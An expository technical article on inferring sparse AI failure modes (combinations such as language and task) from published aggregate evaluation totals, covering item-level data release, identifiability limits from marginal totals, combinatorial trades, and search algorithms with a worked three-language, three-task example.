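# Recovering rare AI failure modes from aggregate evaluation statistics

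## What is to be recovered, and from which statistics

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a system, today usually a large language model, a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. The public mostly sees aggregate statistics, such as an overall failure rate and perhaps separate rates for each language, task or category of risk. Recovering rare failure modes means using these statistics to identify the particular combinations of circumstances in which the system fails, such as one language together with one task. This approach assumes that failures occur in only a few of the many possible combinations. Most of the relevant theory was developed for other problems, and nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a real AI evaluation.

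### What a run records and what reaches the reader

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, describes the usual way of evaluating an AI system. Testers choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that each consist of many items. They score the system on every item, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then average the scores into a few figures. At the end of a run they therefore have a table with one row per item, which records the prompt, the test conditions, the system's answer, its score, and often labels such as the language of the prompt.

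Most of that table is not passed on. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, says testers routinely discard it once they have the averages. In an earlier version, *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to reporting a single exam average with no access to the individual questions. Developers condense the results further for general readers. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), for example, has a summary table for each Claude model and refers readers to a longer document, the system card, for the benchmark results.

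"Rare" here means rare in the test as a whole, even if the failure is common for the people it affects. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, 60 of them combine a certain language with a certain task, and the system fails on 21 of those 60. The system fails 35% of the time for people who use it for that task in that language, but the 21 failures add only 0.21 percentage points to the overall failure rate, where they are easy to miss.

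Burnell and colleagues give the real example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Burnell and others made the same point in an earlier paper, *Not a Number* (2022), using the Animal-AI competition, where agents with equal averages can have very different patterns of success and failure.

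In a newer example, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, though they did worse when they had to succeed every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but a reader could not infer this from the headline score. The 73% is a proportion of the failures, so it depends on how many visual prompts the test contains and does not by itself give the chance that a model fails a visual prompt. Visual perception is also a broad category, and the figure does not show which combinations of picture and question cause the failures.

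### The argument over publishing item by item

An analyst with the full table, meaning the labels and score of every item, could count the failures in each combination of labels, so there would be little to recover. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues asked for every system's recorded result on every item, along with the items' labels and annotations. They also asked for breakdowns by any feature that might affect performance and for benchmarks that vary such features systematically. They cited a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

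Since then, the infrastructure for sharing item-level results has improved more than the practice of sharing them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues pointed to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark whose developers had released item-level results for a variety of models. The 2026 position paper comes with a repository, OpenEval, that holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format and a shared database, which by May 2026 contained more than 200,000 aggregate results. The format allows item-level records in an optional companion file, but Batzner and colleagues still describe standardized item-level data as rare.

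Opponents of release worry mainly about contamination, in which public test items end up in a model's training data and make later scores less meaningful. The records also have to be cleaned, converted and stored. Burnell and colleagues add that some reasons are self-interested, because researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish the follow-up analysis first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that testers can hold some items back, restrict access to verified users or publish after an embargo, and that release requires no new model runs because the responses already exist. This last point seems fair for a single release, but less so for a shared archive, which the paper concedes takes sustained effort to maintain. There is real disagreement about contamination, and practice remains cautious. Kelly and colleagues, for example,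 released only about a fifth of their prompts.

A compromise looks possible if the goal is only to locate failures. The analyst needs each item's labels and score but not its text, and a table of labels and scores would reveal little that a model could train on. But without the text, outsiders could not check the labels or add new ones.

Rerunning the benchmark is a poor substitute for the missing records. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the rerun selected different examples despite using the same recipe. On another, the official records for one model contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually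 Measure* (2026) reports a similar comparison with HELM, which found close agreement on some benchmarks, such as the arithmetic set GSM8K, and substantial disagreement on others. An outsider who wants to know where a particular published evaluation went wrong often has only its totals to work from.

### Failure modes, slices and shares

A *failure mode* is a specific combination of circumstances in which a system fails, such as a particular language and task. The *catalogue* is the list of N candidate failure modes that an analyst considers. The analyst draws it up before looking at the totals, so most entries will usually contain no failed prompts. We assume that every failed prompt belongs to exactly one entry.

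A *slice* is a subset of the test prompts, defined by a shared property, for which the evaluation reports a result. Examples are all prompts in Swahili and all prompts that ask for a summary. The result is normally the failure rate within the slice, and these rates cannot be added across slices. If a system fails 10% of the prompts in one language and 10% in another, its failure rate across both languages is 10%, not 20%.

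*Failure shares* do add up. A failure share is the number of failures of one kind as a percentage of all test prompts. To turn a slice's failure rate into a share, multiply it by the slice's weight, which is the fraction of all test prompts that belong to the slice:

failure share = weight of the slice × failure rate within the slice

The category weights can differ a lot. In Humanity's First Exam, 8 of the 544 prompts test causal and counterfactual reasoning and 52 test constraint satisfaction. If a model failed half the prompts in each category, its causal and counterfactual reasoning failures would account for about 0.7% of all prompts and its constraint satisfaction failures for about 4.8%.

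Published data often do not permit this step. Batzner and colleagues found that the field for the number of samples behind a result was filled in only 30% of the time, averaged over 31 reporting formats. Without those numbers, or a description of the benchmark that supplies them, an analyst has to guess the weights. The overall score can also cause errors. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average over tasks, as on the leaderboard of the 200-task benchmark BIG-bench, treats every task as equally important whatever its size. An analyst who mistakes such an average for a percentage of all prompts will find that the totals contradict each other.

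A *one-way marginal* is the total failure share of all modes with a given attribute value, such as Swahili. A *two-way marginal* is the total for a pair of values, such as Swahili and summarizing. If language and task are the only attributes, each two-way marginal is the failure share of a single mode. But if the catalogue also distinguishes categories of risk, each two-way marginal adds up the shares of several modes.

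### The equation

Let x be the list of the N unknown failure shares, one for each mode in the catalogue, and let y be the list of M published totals, already converted into shares. Each total is a sum of some of the unknowns. The *measurement matrix* A records which ones: it has a row for every published statistic and a column for every candidate mode, with a 1 where the mode counts towards the statistic and a 0 where it does not. The whole problem is then

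y = Ax, with x ≥ 0,

where the inequality holds because no share can be negative.

Recovery is difficult because M is usually far smaller than N. For example, an evaluation with 10 languages, 20 tasks and 5 risk categories has a catalogue of 1,000 entries but only 35 one-way marginals. Publishing every two-way marginal would add only 350 more. With fewer equations than unknowns, many different lists x can produce the same totals.

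The analyst might still be able to recover x because few of its entries are nonzero. The set of modes that occur is the *support* of x, and the number of modes in it is the *sparsity*, K. The statistics *identify* x if only one list of values both fits them and satisfies the stated assumptions, for example that K is at most 3.

We can look for a sparse answer in two ways. The ℓ0 problem is to find the x with the fewest non-zero entries among all x ≥ 0 with Ax = y. The ℓ1 problem keeps the same constraints but minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This makes it a linear programme, which computers can solve routinely even when it is large.

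### A running example

Consider an evaluation with three languages, L1 to L3, and three tasks, T1 to T3. The catalogue contains all nine combinations. In truth the system fails in three of them:

- (L1,T1), with a failure share of 0.21%
- (L1,T2), with 0.50%
- (L2,T3), with 1.37%

So K is 3 and N is 9. The testers publish only the six one-way marginals and the overall failure rate. Here is the matrix A, with the published values beside it:

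| Statistic | L1,T1 | L1,T2 | L1,T3 | L2,T1 | L2,T2 | L2,T3 | L3,T1 | L3,T2 | L3,T3 | Published value, y (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| L2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| L3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| T2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
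| T3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Overall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 |

The values are shares, but a real publication would more likely have printed rates. If the test had 10,000 prompts, with 2,000 in L1, 5,000 in L2 and 3,000 in L3, the published failure rates would be 3.55% for L1, 2.74% for L2 and zero for L3. L1 would look like the worst language, although L2 accounts for nearly twice as many failures (137 against 71). Multiplying the rates by the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives back the shares 0.71, 1.37 and 0, which add up to the overall 2.08. Without the weights, the rates add up to 6.29, which has no meaning.

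The seven statistics give only five independent equations for the nine unknowns, because the language totals and the task totals each add up to the overall rate. If the unknowns can be recovered at all, recovering them will also require the constraint that no share is negative and the assumption that few modes occur.

### How often, which, and is that all?

Readers of an evaluation may want to know how often the system fails, which modes cause the failures, or whether the list of those modes is complete. They can get a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another.

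Counting failures gives the system's overall failure rate, which is 2.08% in the example. That rate holds only for this mix of prompts. Burnell and colleagues note that the face classifier's accuracy would rise sharply on a test made entirely of light-skinned faces, with no change in the program. Humanity's First Exam is instead weighted toward failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five calibration models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam's error rates describe prompts already known to cause errors, not everyday use.

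The overall rate is not enough to identify the responsible modes. A system that failed equally often in all nine combinations, with a share of about 0.23% each, would have the same 2.08% rate. The recovery problem, written as y = Ax, is to find the responsible modes.

Completeness is harder, because the equation covers only the modes in the catalogue and only the failures that occurred in the test. A mode that the test never triggered contributes nothing to any total, so no method of solving for x can reveal it. A catalogue can also lack the attribute that matters. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal is afraid of which. Grouping the puzzles by how models' scores on them varied together produced three clusters that followed the correct answer: "sheep" made up one, "wolf" dominated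 another, and "mouse" and "cat" shared the third. Models seemed to differ partly in which animals they tended to name. Few analysts would have thought to list "the answer is a wolf" as a candidate failure mode, and totals by language and task alone would have given them no reason to.

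## Theory: when the statistics determine the failure modes

The running example has nine unknown failure shares but only five independent equations, so the shares can change in many ways without changing any published total. Whether the totals determine the failure modes depends on which changes these are and how many modes each one involves.

### Changes that leave every total the same

The *null space* of A is the set of all lists z with Az = 0. Two lists of failure shares, x and x′, produce the same published totals exactly when their difference lies in the null space, because Ax = Ax′ is equivalent to A(x − x′) = 0. Every nonzero list in the null space has both positive and negative entries, because it describes a change in which some modes gain failures, others lose them, and the gains and losses cancel in every statistic. In the running example, the null space has 9 − 5 = 4 dimensions.

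The simplest such change involves two languages and two tasks. It adds some amount to (L1,T1) and (L2,T2) and subtracts the same amount from (L1,T2) and (L2,T1). Each language total and each task total includes one mode that gained and one that lost, so no total changes. For example, a system with failure shares of 0.5% at (L1,T1) and 0.5% at (L2,T2) has the same one-way totals as a system with 0.5% at (L1,T2) and 0.5% at (L2,T1). Both systems would have 0.5% for each language and each task, and 1% overall. A preference for fewer modes can't distinguish them, since both have two.

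The same ambiguity appears in a problem about rankings. *Inferring Rankings Using Constrained Sensing* (Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) studies how to recover how common each complete ranking of n items is in a population, using only totals such as the proportion of people who put item i in position j. The equation is again y = Ax, with a matrix of zeros and ones that the analyst cannot choose. In Example II-C.1, one ranking swaps items 1 and 2 of a reference order, another swaps items 3 and 4, a third makes both swaps, and a fourth makes neither. Equal weights on the two single-swap rankings give the same totals as equal weights on the other two. Whether a ranking makes the first swap corresponds exactly to the language in the evaluation, and whether it makes the second corresponds exactly to the task.

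This kind of ambiguity is impossible among lists with at most K nonzero entries exactly when every 2K columns of A are linearly independent. Suppose two different lists of this kind give the same totals. Their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries and lies in the null space, so some set of at most 2K columns is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of those columns, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. Conversely, if 2K columns are dependent, we can leave up to K terms of that sum on one side of the equation and move the others, also at most K, to the other side. This gives two different lists with at most K nonzero entries each and the same totals.

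That equivalence holds for lists with entries of either sign. Failure shares cannot be negative, so the independence of every 2K columns is still sufficient but may not be necessary. Two different nonnegative lists of at most K modes can produce the same statistics only if the null space contains a change with at most K gains and at most K losses, because the gains must all come from one list and the losses from the other.

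With one-way totals (an overall rate and separate breakdowns by language and by task), the rule guarantees recovery only if all the failures fall into one mode. Any two columns of the running example's matrix are independent, so a single failure mode is always recoverable. Two failure modes are not always recoverable, because the four columns involved in the swap are dependent.

### When the sparsest answer is wrong

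The swap produces a tie between the truth and a rival of the same size. With four modes, the truth may not be among the sparsest answers at all. Suppose the system fails in all four combinations of two languages and two tasks, with the shares in the second column of this table:

| Failure mode | Truth (%) | First rival (%) | Second rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1,T1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L1,T2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
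| L2,T1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| L2,T2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

All three lists give 0.6% for L1, 0.4% for L2, 0.3% for T1 and 0.7% for T2. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the true rates of (L1,T1) and (L2,T2) and subtracting 0.1 from the other two modes removes (L2,T1) and gives the first rival. A change of 0.2 in the opposite direction removes (L1,T1) and gives the second. No two-mode list fits, because it would have to pair each language with one task, and each language total would then equal a task total. A search for the fewest modes will therefore return one of the rivals. Both rivals omit a mode that occurs, and the second also triples the share of (L2,T1).

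Jagabathula and Shah show the same for their four rankings. Whatever positive weights the four have, three of them can reproduce the totals. The two rivals in the table illustrate another case they give. Suppose the first rival is the truth. Its three columns of A are linearly independent, so no other weights on those three modes would fit, but the second rival fits equally well with a different set of three modes. Linear independence among the columns of the modes that occur is necessary for recovery but not sufficient.

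### Two-way totals and the limit at 2^t

More detailed statistics shrink the null space. Two-way totals remove the ambiguity when the catalogue covers only languages and tasks, but adding a third attribute brings it back.

An analyst with every two-way total may still be unable to distinguish two systems that have no failure mode in common. With three attributes that each take the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible failure modes, from 000 to 111. Four contain an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four an odd number (001, 010, 100 and 111). A two-way total fixes two of the three digits and adds the shares of the two remaining modes, one even and one odd. The total for modes that begin with 00, for example, is the share of 000 plus the share of 001. If one system has a failure share of 0.5% in each even mode and zero in each odd mode, and another has the reverse, all twelve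 two-way totals are 0.5% for both systems. Both also have one-way totals of 1% and an overall failure rate of 2%.

This pattern generalizes. A total is t-way if it fixes the values of t attributes. If the evaluation publishes all t-way totals, every change that preserves them increases at least 2^t modes and decreases at least 2^t others. Kahle (2008) proved this in *Neighborliness of Marginal Polytopes* for tables that classify counts by several attributes. His proof starts with two-valued attributes and extends to any number of values by merging each attribute's values into two groups.

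A short induction on t also proves this. Some attribute must take at least two values among the changed modes, since a change to a single mode would alter the totals. We split the changed modes by that attribute's value. Within each value, the change preserves all (t−1)-way totals of the other attributes, because each of those is a t-way total of the full table. So every step from t−1 to t at least doubles the minimum number of gains and losses. The minimum is one gain and one loss when t = 0, where the only published figure is the overall rate.

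It follows that t-way totals guarantee recovery for K below 2^t. This guarantee is stronger than the 2K-column rule suggests, because if fewer than 2^t modes occur, no other list of nonnegative shares fits the totals, however many modes it uses. Any other list with the same totals would have to reduce the shares of at least 2^t modes, which is more than the true list contains. The guarantee ends at K = 2^t, because an analyst can build the even-odd pattern on any t + 1 attributes by picking two values for each and holding the remaining attributes fixed. Kahle notes that attributes with more values do not improve the limit, and gives the example of three attributes with three values each, where two-way totals still allow changes with four gains and four losses.

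The theory of block designs, a branch of combinatorics, provides an independent check. *On the volumes and affine types of trades* (Ghorbani, Kamali and colleagues, 2018) defines a [t]-trade as two disjoint collections of subsets such that every group of at most t elements lies in equally many subsets from each collection. Either collection can therefore replace the other without changing these counts. In terms of failure modes, each element is a yes-or-no attribute, and each subset is the mode in which exactly the attributes it contains are "yes". *On the gaps of the spectrum of volumes of trades* (Krotov, 2018) proves that two disjoint collections form a [t]-trade exactly when, for any fixed values of any t attributes, both contain the same number of modes with those values. A [t]-trade is thus two sets of failure modes, all equally large, with identical t-way totals.

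The smallest trade has 2^t subsets on each side, the same number that Kahle found. Krotov credits the result to earlier researchers who reached it independently. Ghorbani and colleagues also describe all the smallest trades, which are even-odd patterns like the one above, except that several attributes may switch values together as if they were one.

Krotov's own theorem covers the next sizes up. For two-way totals, trades can have 4, 6 or 7 modes on each side but not 5. This gap doesn't help with recovery, because the theorem treats all modes as equally large, and adding the same fifth mode to both the even list and the odd list keeps them indistinguishable.

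The limit depends only on t, so it is no better for larger catalogues, even though they come with many more statistics. For example, ten attributes with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 candidate modes. There are 40 one-way totals, but each attribute's four totals add up to the overall rate, so only 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 are independent. Each of the 45 pairs of attributes has 16 totals, which add 3 × 3 = 9 independent numbers, bringing the total to 31 + 45 × 9 = 436.

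| Published totals | Totals | Independent numbers | Largest K with guaranteed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 40 | 31 | 1 |
| Two-way | 720 | 436 | 3 |
| Three-way | 7,680 | 3,676 | 7 |

The two-way totals contain 436 independent numbers but guarantee recovery of only three failure modes. If an analyst could choose 436 statistics freely, with arbitrary weights in place of the zeros and ones, every set of 436 columns could be independent, and any 218 failure modes would be recoverable in principle. The difference comes entirely from how totals by attribute group the modes.

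### Two conditions on the failures that occur

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every possible list of K modes, so a particular list can be uniquely determined even when the guarantee doesn't apply. The running example has three modes and only one-way totals, which puts it well outside the guarantee, but only one answer with three modes or fewer fits those totals. L3 has no failures, so it has no modes. Each of the three tasks has failures, so each has at least one mode, and an answer with at most three modes must have exactly one per task. The 0.71% for L1 must then be a sum of complete task totals. Of the task totals 0.21%, 0.50% and 1.37%, only the first two add up to 0.71%, so T1 and T2 belong to L1 and T3 belongs to L2.

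Jagabathula and Shah turned this kind of reasoning into two conditions on the list of modes that occur. Restated for failure modes, they are:

- *Unique witness*: for each failure mode that occurs, at least one published statistic counts that mode and no other mode that occurs.
- *Linear independence of the sizes*: if p1, …, pK are the failure shares and c1, …, cK are whole numbers between −K and K, then c1p1 + … + cKpK is zero only when all the c's are zero.

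If both conditions hold, the true list of failure modes is the only one with K or fewer modes that fits the statistics, and a simple search algorithm works.

The unique-witness condition excludes overlapping patterns. In a table of languages and tasks, a mode lacks a witness when its language also fails on another task and its task also fails in another language. All four modes in the earlier example (0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3) lack a witness. So does the middle mode of each three-mode rival, such as (L1,T2) in the first rival, which shares L1 with one mode and T2 with the other. A realistic case would be a system that is weak in one language on every task and weak at one task in every language. The mode where the two weaknesses meet shares both of its one-way totals with other modes.

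The condition on sizes rules out arithmetic coincidences among them. The two modes of the swap each have a witness, but their sizes are equal, so 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 and the condition fails. It also fails if one size is the sum of two others, or twice another. In the running example, no combination of 0.21, 0.50 and 1.37 with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, not all zero, gives zero, so both conditions hold. If the third size had been 1.42, the condition would have failed because 2 × 0.21 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.42, although only one set of three modes would still have fit the totals. Because failure counts are whole numbers, such coincidences are a real possibility when the counts are small.

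The proof uses both conditions. Because of the witnesses, each true share appears by itself as one of the published totals. A rival list with at most K modes must produce each of these K numbers by adding up some of its own shares. Its shares must also have the same sum as the true shares, because the overall rate is the same.

If all the rival's shares are needed to build the K numbers, each can be used only once, and they must be the true shares in some order. Every other total can be split into those shares in only one way, which determines which statistics each share belongs to and therefore which mode it is. If one of the rival's shares is unused, the K numbers are built from fewer than K shares, so some whole-number combination of the true shares must be zero, which the condition on sizes rules out. In a long list the whole numbers in that combination could be larger than K, so the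 safest reading of the condition is that it excludes all such zero combinations, however large their whole numbers.

Jagabathula and Shah proved the theorem for rankings. Their argument also applies to failure totals if the true and rival shares have the same sum and different modes count towards different sets of statistics. The overall rate ensures the first condition, and a separate breakdown for every attribute ensures the second.

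Recovery from failure totals does not require the unique-witness condition, although a later paper, *Inferring Sparse Preference Lists from Partial Information* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2020), describes the condition as necessary. In the earlier example with three two-valued attributes and two-way totals, suppose failures occur at 000, 001, 010 and 100. The mode 000 shares each of its two-way totals with one of the others, so it has no witness. But the only change that keeps all the totals the same is the even-odd pattern. Shifting failures towards the even modes would mean taking some from 111, and shifting them towards the odd modes would mean taking some from 011. Neither 111 nor 011 has any failures to remove, so only the true list fits the totals. An analyst who finds that a mode has no witness cannot rely on this particular guarantee, but may still have a unique answer.

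### Why a sparse fit does not show that failures are sparse

All these results assume that the true list has few modes. An analyst who starts from the totals and finds a short list that reproduces them cannot, in general, conclude that the system fails in only a few ways.

A small set of modes can match the totals exactly and still be far from the actual distribution of failures. As an extreme case, suppose a system's failures are spread evenly over all 1,048,576 modes of the ten-attribute catalogue, so each value of each attribute accounts for a quarter of the failures. Four modes can reproduce all 40 one-way totals exactly if each has a quarter of the failures: one in which every attribute takes its first value, one in which every attribute takes its second value, and so on. For two-way totals, 64 modes are enough if they form an orthogonal array, a design in which every pair of values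 occurs equally often for every two attributes.

Even without such symmetry, a fairly short list of nonnegative shares can exactly reproduce any totals that a longer one produces. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in convex geometry, the short list needs no more modes than there are independent statistics. In the ten-attribute catalogue, this means at most 31 modes for the one-way totals and 436 for the two-way totals. For rankings of n items, the limit is (n − 1)² + 1.

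If the analyst accepts some error, the fit can use even fewer rankings. Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2010), in *Sparse Choice Models*, proved that any distribution over rankings has a sparse approximation that roughly matches its totals. The 2020 paper shows that n/ε² rankings are enough, where ε is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all n² totals. For 100 items, an exact fit may need up to 9,802 rankings, while 400 are enough for ε = 0.5. That ε corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point per total, which is large given that the totals average only 1%.

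The proof uses T rankings drawn at random from the true distribution, or from any other with the same totals, and treats this sample as a distribution. If a total has the true value D, its value in the sample has a variance of at most D/T. The n² totals add up to n, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most n/T. At least one possible sample must have a sum of squared errors no larger than this average, and choosing T = n/ε² gives the result. The argument does not require the original distribution to be sparse.

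A random sample of failures can also approximate the failure statistics. In the ten-attribute catalogue, each failure counts towards 45 two-way totals. If the totals are expressed as fractions of all failures, a sample of T failures has an expected squared error, summed over the totals, of at most 45/T. With T = 200, the typical error is about 1.8 percentage points on totals that average 6.25%. A set of at most 200 modes can therefore roughly match the totals, even if the true failures occupy the whole catalogue.

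This suits Farias and colleagues, who want a compact model that supports decisions. When they used sparse fits to choose which products a shop should offer, the loss in revenue was no more than 3.3% on average. They acknowledge that the underlying distribution may not be sparse. But a compact list of the wrong modes would be little use to someone who wants to find and repair the causes of failures.

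Checking the fit for unique witnesses does not remove the problem. Farias and colleagues also proved that certain distributions that give every ranking some weight, provided they are not too concentrated, have sparse approximations in which every ranking has a unique witness. The running example shows something similar on a small scale, and with an exact fit. Its three-mode answer meets both conditions, but the same seven totals would result from five modes:

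- (L1,T1), with a failure share of 0.11%
- (L1,T2), with 0.50%
- (L1,T3), with 0.10%
- (L2,T1), with 0.10%
- (L2,T3), with 1.27%

Only the assumption that failures are few favours the shorter list.

The 2^t limit is one exception. If an evaluation's published results include all t-way totals and a list of fewer than 2^t modes reproduces them exactly, no other nonnegative list can, so the analyst does not need to assume sparsity. For example, if three modes exactly reproduce every two-way total and the catalogue is complete, they are the true modes. This guarantee does not cover a list of thirty modes, which would remain a hypothesis to test on new prompts even if it matched every total.

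## Theory: searching for the fewest failure modes

When only one short list of failure modes fits the totals, an analyst still has to find it. The obvious way to solve the ℓ0 problem is to try every support, first each single mode, then each pair, then each set of three, until one fits. Checking one support is easy, since it only requires solving the equations for its few unknowns and confirming that none is negative, but there can be too many supports to check. The nine candidates in the running example form only 84 sets of three, while a catalogue of 10,000 candidates has about 8.3 × 10^17 sets of five. A computer that checked a million of those per second would need about 26,000 years.

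A published total of zero rules out every mode that counts towards it, since shares cannot be negative. In the running example, the zero for L3 removes three of the nine modes and leaves 20 possible sets of three. In the catalogue of ten attributes with four values each, suppose failures occur in five modes picked at random. On average, about three of each attribute's four values then have any failures, and the zeros among the one-way totals cut the 1,048,576 candidates to about 70,000. There are still far too many sets of five to try one by one.

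### Branch and bound

Integer programming solves the ℓ0 problem without visiting most supports. It gives each candidate mode j a switch, z_j, which is 1 if the mode may occur and 0 if it may not. The problem becomes

minimize z_1 + … + z_N, subject to Ax = y and 0 ≤ x_j ≤ u_j z_j, with every z_j equal to 0 or 1,

where u_j is an upper limit on the share of mode j. In most applications the analyst has to estimate these limits, which Bertsimas and Johnson (2023), in *Compressed Sensing*, count as a weakness of the method. Failure totals supply them for free, because a mode's share cannot exceed the smallest total that includes it.

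The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear programme, and its answer is a lower bound on the length of any list of modes. Each mode here adds x_j/u_j to the count, which is the fraction of its limit that it uses.

The relaxed problem is enough to solve the running example. The limit for both (L1,T1) and (L2,T1) is T1's total of 0.21, so their fractions add up to 1 however the 0.21 is split. The fractions for the two T2 modes also add up to 1. For T3, the limits are 0.71 for (L1,T3) and 1.37 for (L2,T3), so the fractions add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if the whole 1.37 belongs to (L2,T3). The lower bound is therefore 3. Only the true list reaches it, which agrees with the earlier finding that no other list of three modes fits.

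When some switches remain fractional, the solver picks one and creates two smaller problems, with that switch fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. Repeating this produces a tree of subproblems, and the solver discards a branch in two cases:

- The branch's lower bound shows that it cannot contain a shorter list than the best one found so far.
- The branch has no solution at all, because the modes still allowed cannot produce the totals.

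In the second case, where switching off a certain set of modes leaves no solution, Bertsimas and Johnson's algorithm also adds a rule that at least one of them must be on, and applies it everywhere else in the tree. In the worst case, the tree still has 2^(N+1) − 1 nodes, which for nine candidates is 1,023, more than the number of supports. Bertsimas and Johnson note that in practice such algorithms often find the best answer early and spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. An analyst who stops the search early still has a list of modes and a proven lower bound on the length of the shortest list.

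The proof shows that no shorter list fits, but not that the listed modes are the true ones. In the earlier example with true shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the relaxed problem gives a lower bound of 2.25. Since the number of modes must be a whole number, at least three are needed. The relaxed solution is the second rival, which has exactly three modes, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The solver would stop there and correctly report an optimal solution, even though the other rival is just as short and the truth has four modes. To look for ties, the analyst can forbid the support just found and solve again. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a solver that can automate this and collect the Rashomon set, meaning all the supports that fit about as well as the best one. That set is more useful than a single optimal list to someone who wants to know where a system fails.

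### How large a problem solvers can handle

Recent progress has mostly come from sparse regression, which looks for a few variables that predict an outcome. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2020) reports that general-purpose solvers could handle about a thousand candidate variables. Specialized methods reached about 100,000 under favourable conditions but could not finish typical problems with 10,000 in two hours. The paper's branch-and-bound program solved problems with up to 8.3 million. It processes each node quickly by updating one variable at a time and reusing results from earlier nodes.

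Several groups have since moved the computation to graphics processors. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) explores many nodes of the search tree in parallel, and *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* reports speedups of ten to a hundred times on difficult problems. Even on an ordinary processor, the method in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) found and certified the best ten variables out of 16,000 in 151 seconds. It searched only 33 nodes, although there are about 3 × 10^35 possible sets of ten variables. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, reached the two-hour time limit on a problem with 8,000 candidate variables.

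An analyst with failure totals should not expect the same performance. The test with 16,000 candidates also had 16,000 measurements, whereas the two-way totals of the ten-attribute catalogue provide only 436 independent numbers for more than a million candidates. With so few equations, solutions to the relaxed problem can spread the failures over many modes with little penalty, and the lower bounds become too weak to discard branches. Bertsimas and Johnson study a problem much closer to y = Ax, with fewer measurements than unknowns, and they claim certified answers only for small instances. On synthetic data, their lists were 6.22% shorter on average than those from three approximate methods, but the computation took several orders of magnitude longer.

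These solvers also add a penalty on the sum of the squared sizes, which makes the search easier but could change the answer. Bertsimas and Johnson minimize the number of nonzero entries plus (1/γ) times the sum of their squares. They prove that a large enough γ leaves a sparsest list optimal, but finding out how large generally requires solving the original problem. For failure shares, the square of the overall failure rate is large enough, because the squared shares cannot add up to more than that. The penalty is then at most 1, which is too small to make an extra mode worthwhile. Among equally short lists, the penalty still favours the one with more even sizes. In the four-mode example, different software therefore gives different wrong answers, because the penalty selects the first rival (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) and the linear relaxation selects the second.

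### The sparsest-fit algorithm

Jagabathula and Shah avoid searching through supports altogether. Their sparsest-fit algorithm works on the totals themselves and builds the modes from the smallest total upwards:

1. Sort the positive totals from smallest to largest.
2. Take the next total and test whether it is the sum of some of the sizes already found.
3. If it is, record that each of those modes counts towards this total.
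4. If it is not, open a new mode whose size is this total, and record that the mode counts towards it.
5. Return to step 2 until no totals remain.

In the running example, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Total | Value (%) | Sum of sizes already found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.21 | none | opens mode A with size 0.21 |
| T2 | 0.50 | none | opens mode B with size 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.71 | 0.21 + 0.50 | A and B both belong to L1 |
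| L2 | 1.37 | none | opens mode C with size 1.37 |
| T3 | 1.37 | 1.37 | C belongs to T3 |
| Overall | 2.08 | 0.21 + 0.50 + 1.37 | all three count towards the overall rate |

The records are now enough to identify the modes. A belongs to T1 and L1, B to T2 and L1, and C to T3 and L2. This matches the true list.

The order matters because a total that combines several modes is larger than the size of any one of them. If every mode has a unique witness, each mode's size appears among the totals, and the algorithm reaches it before any total that combines that mode with others. If no two different sets of modes have the same sum, the test in step 2 never misclassifies a new mode as a combination of old ones, and no total matches more than one combination.

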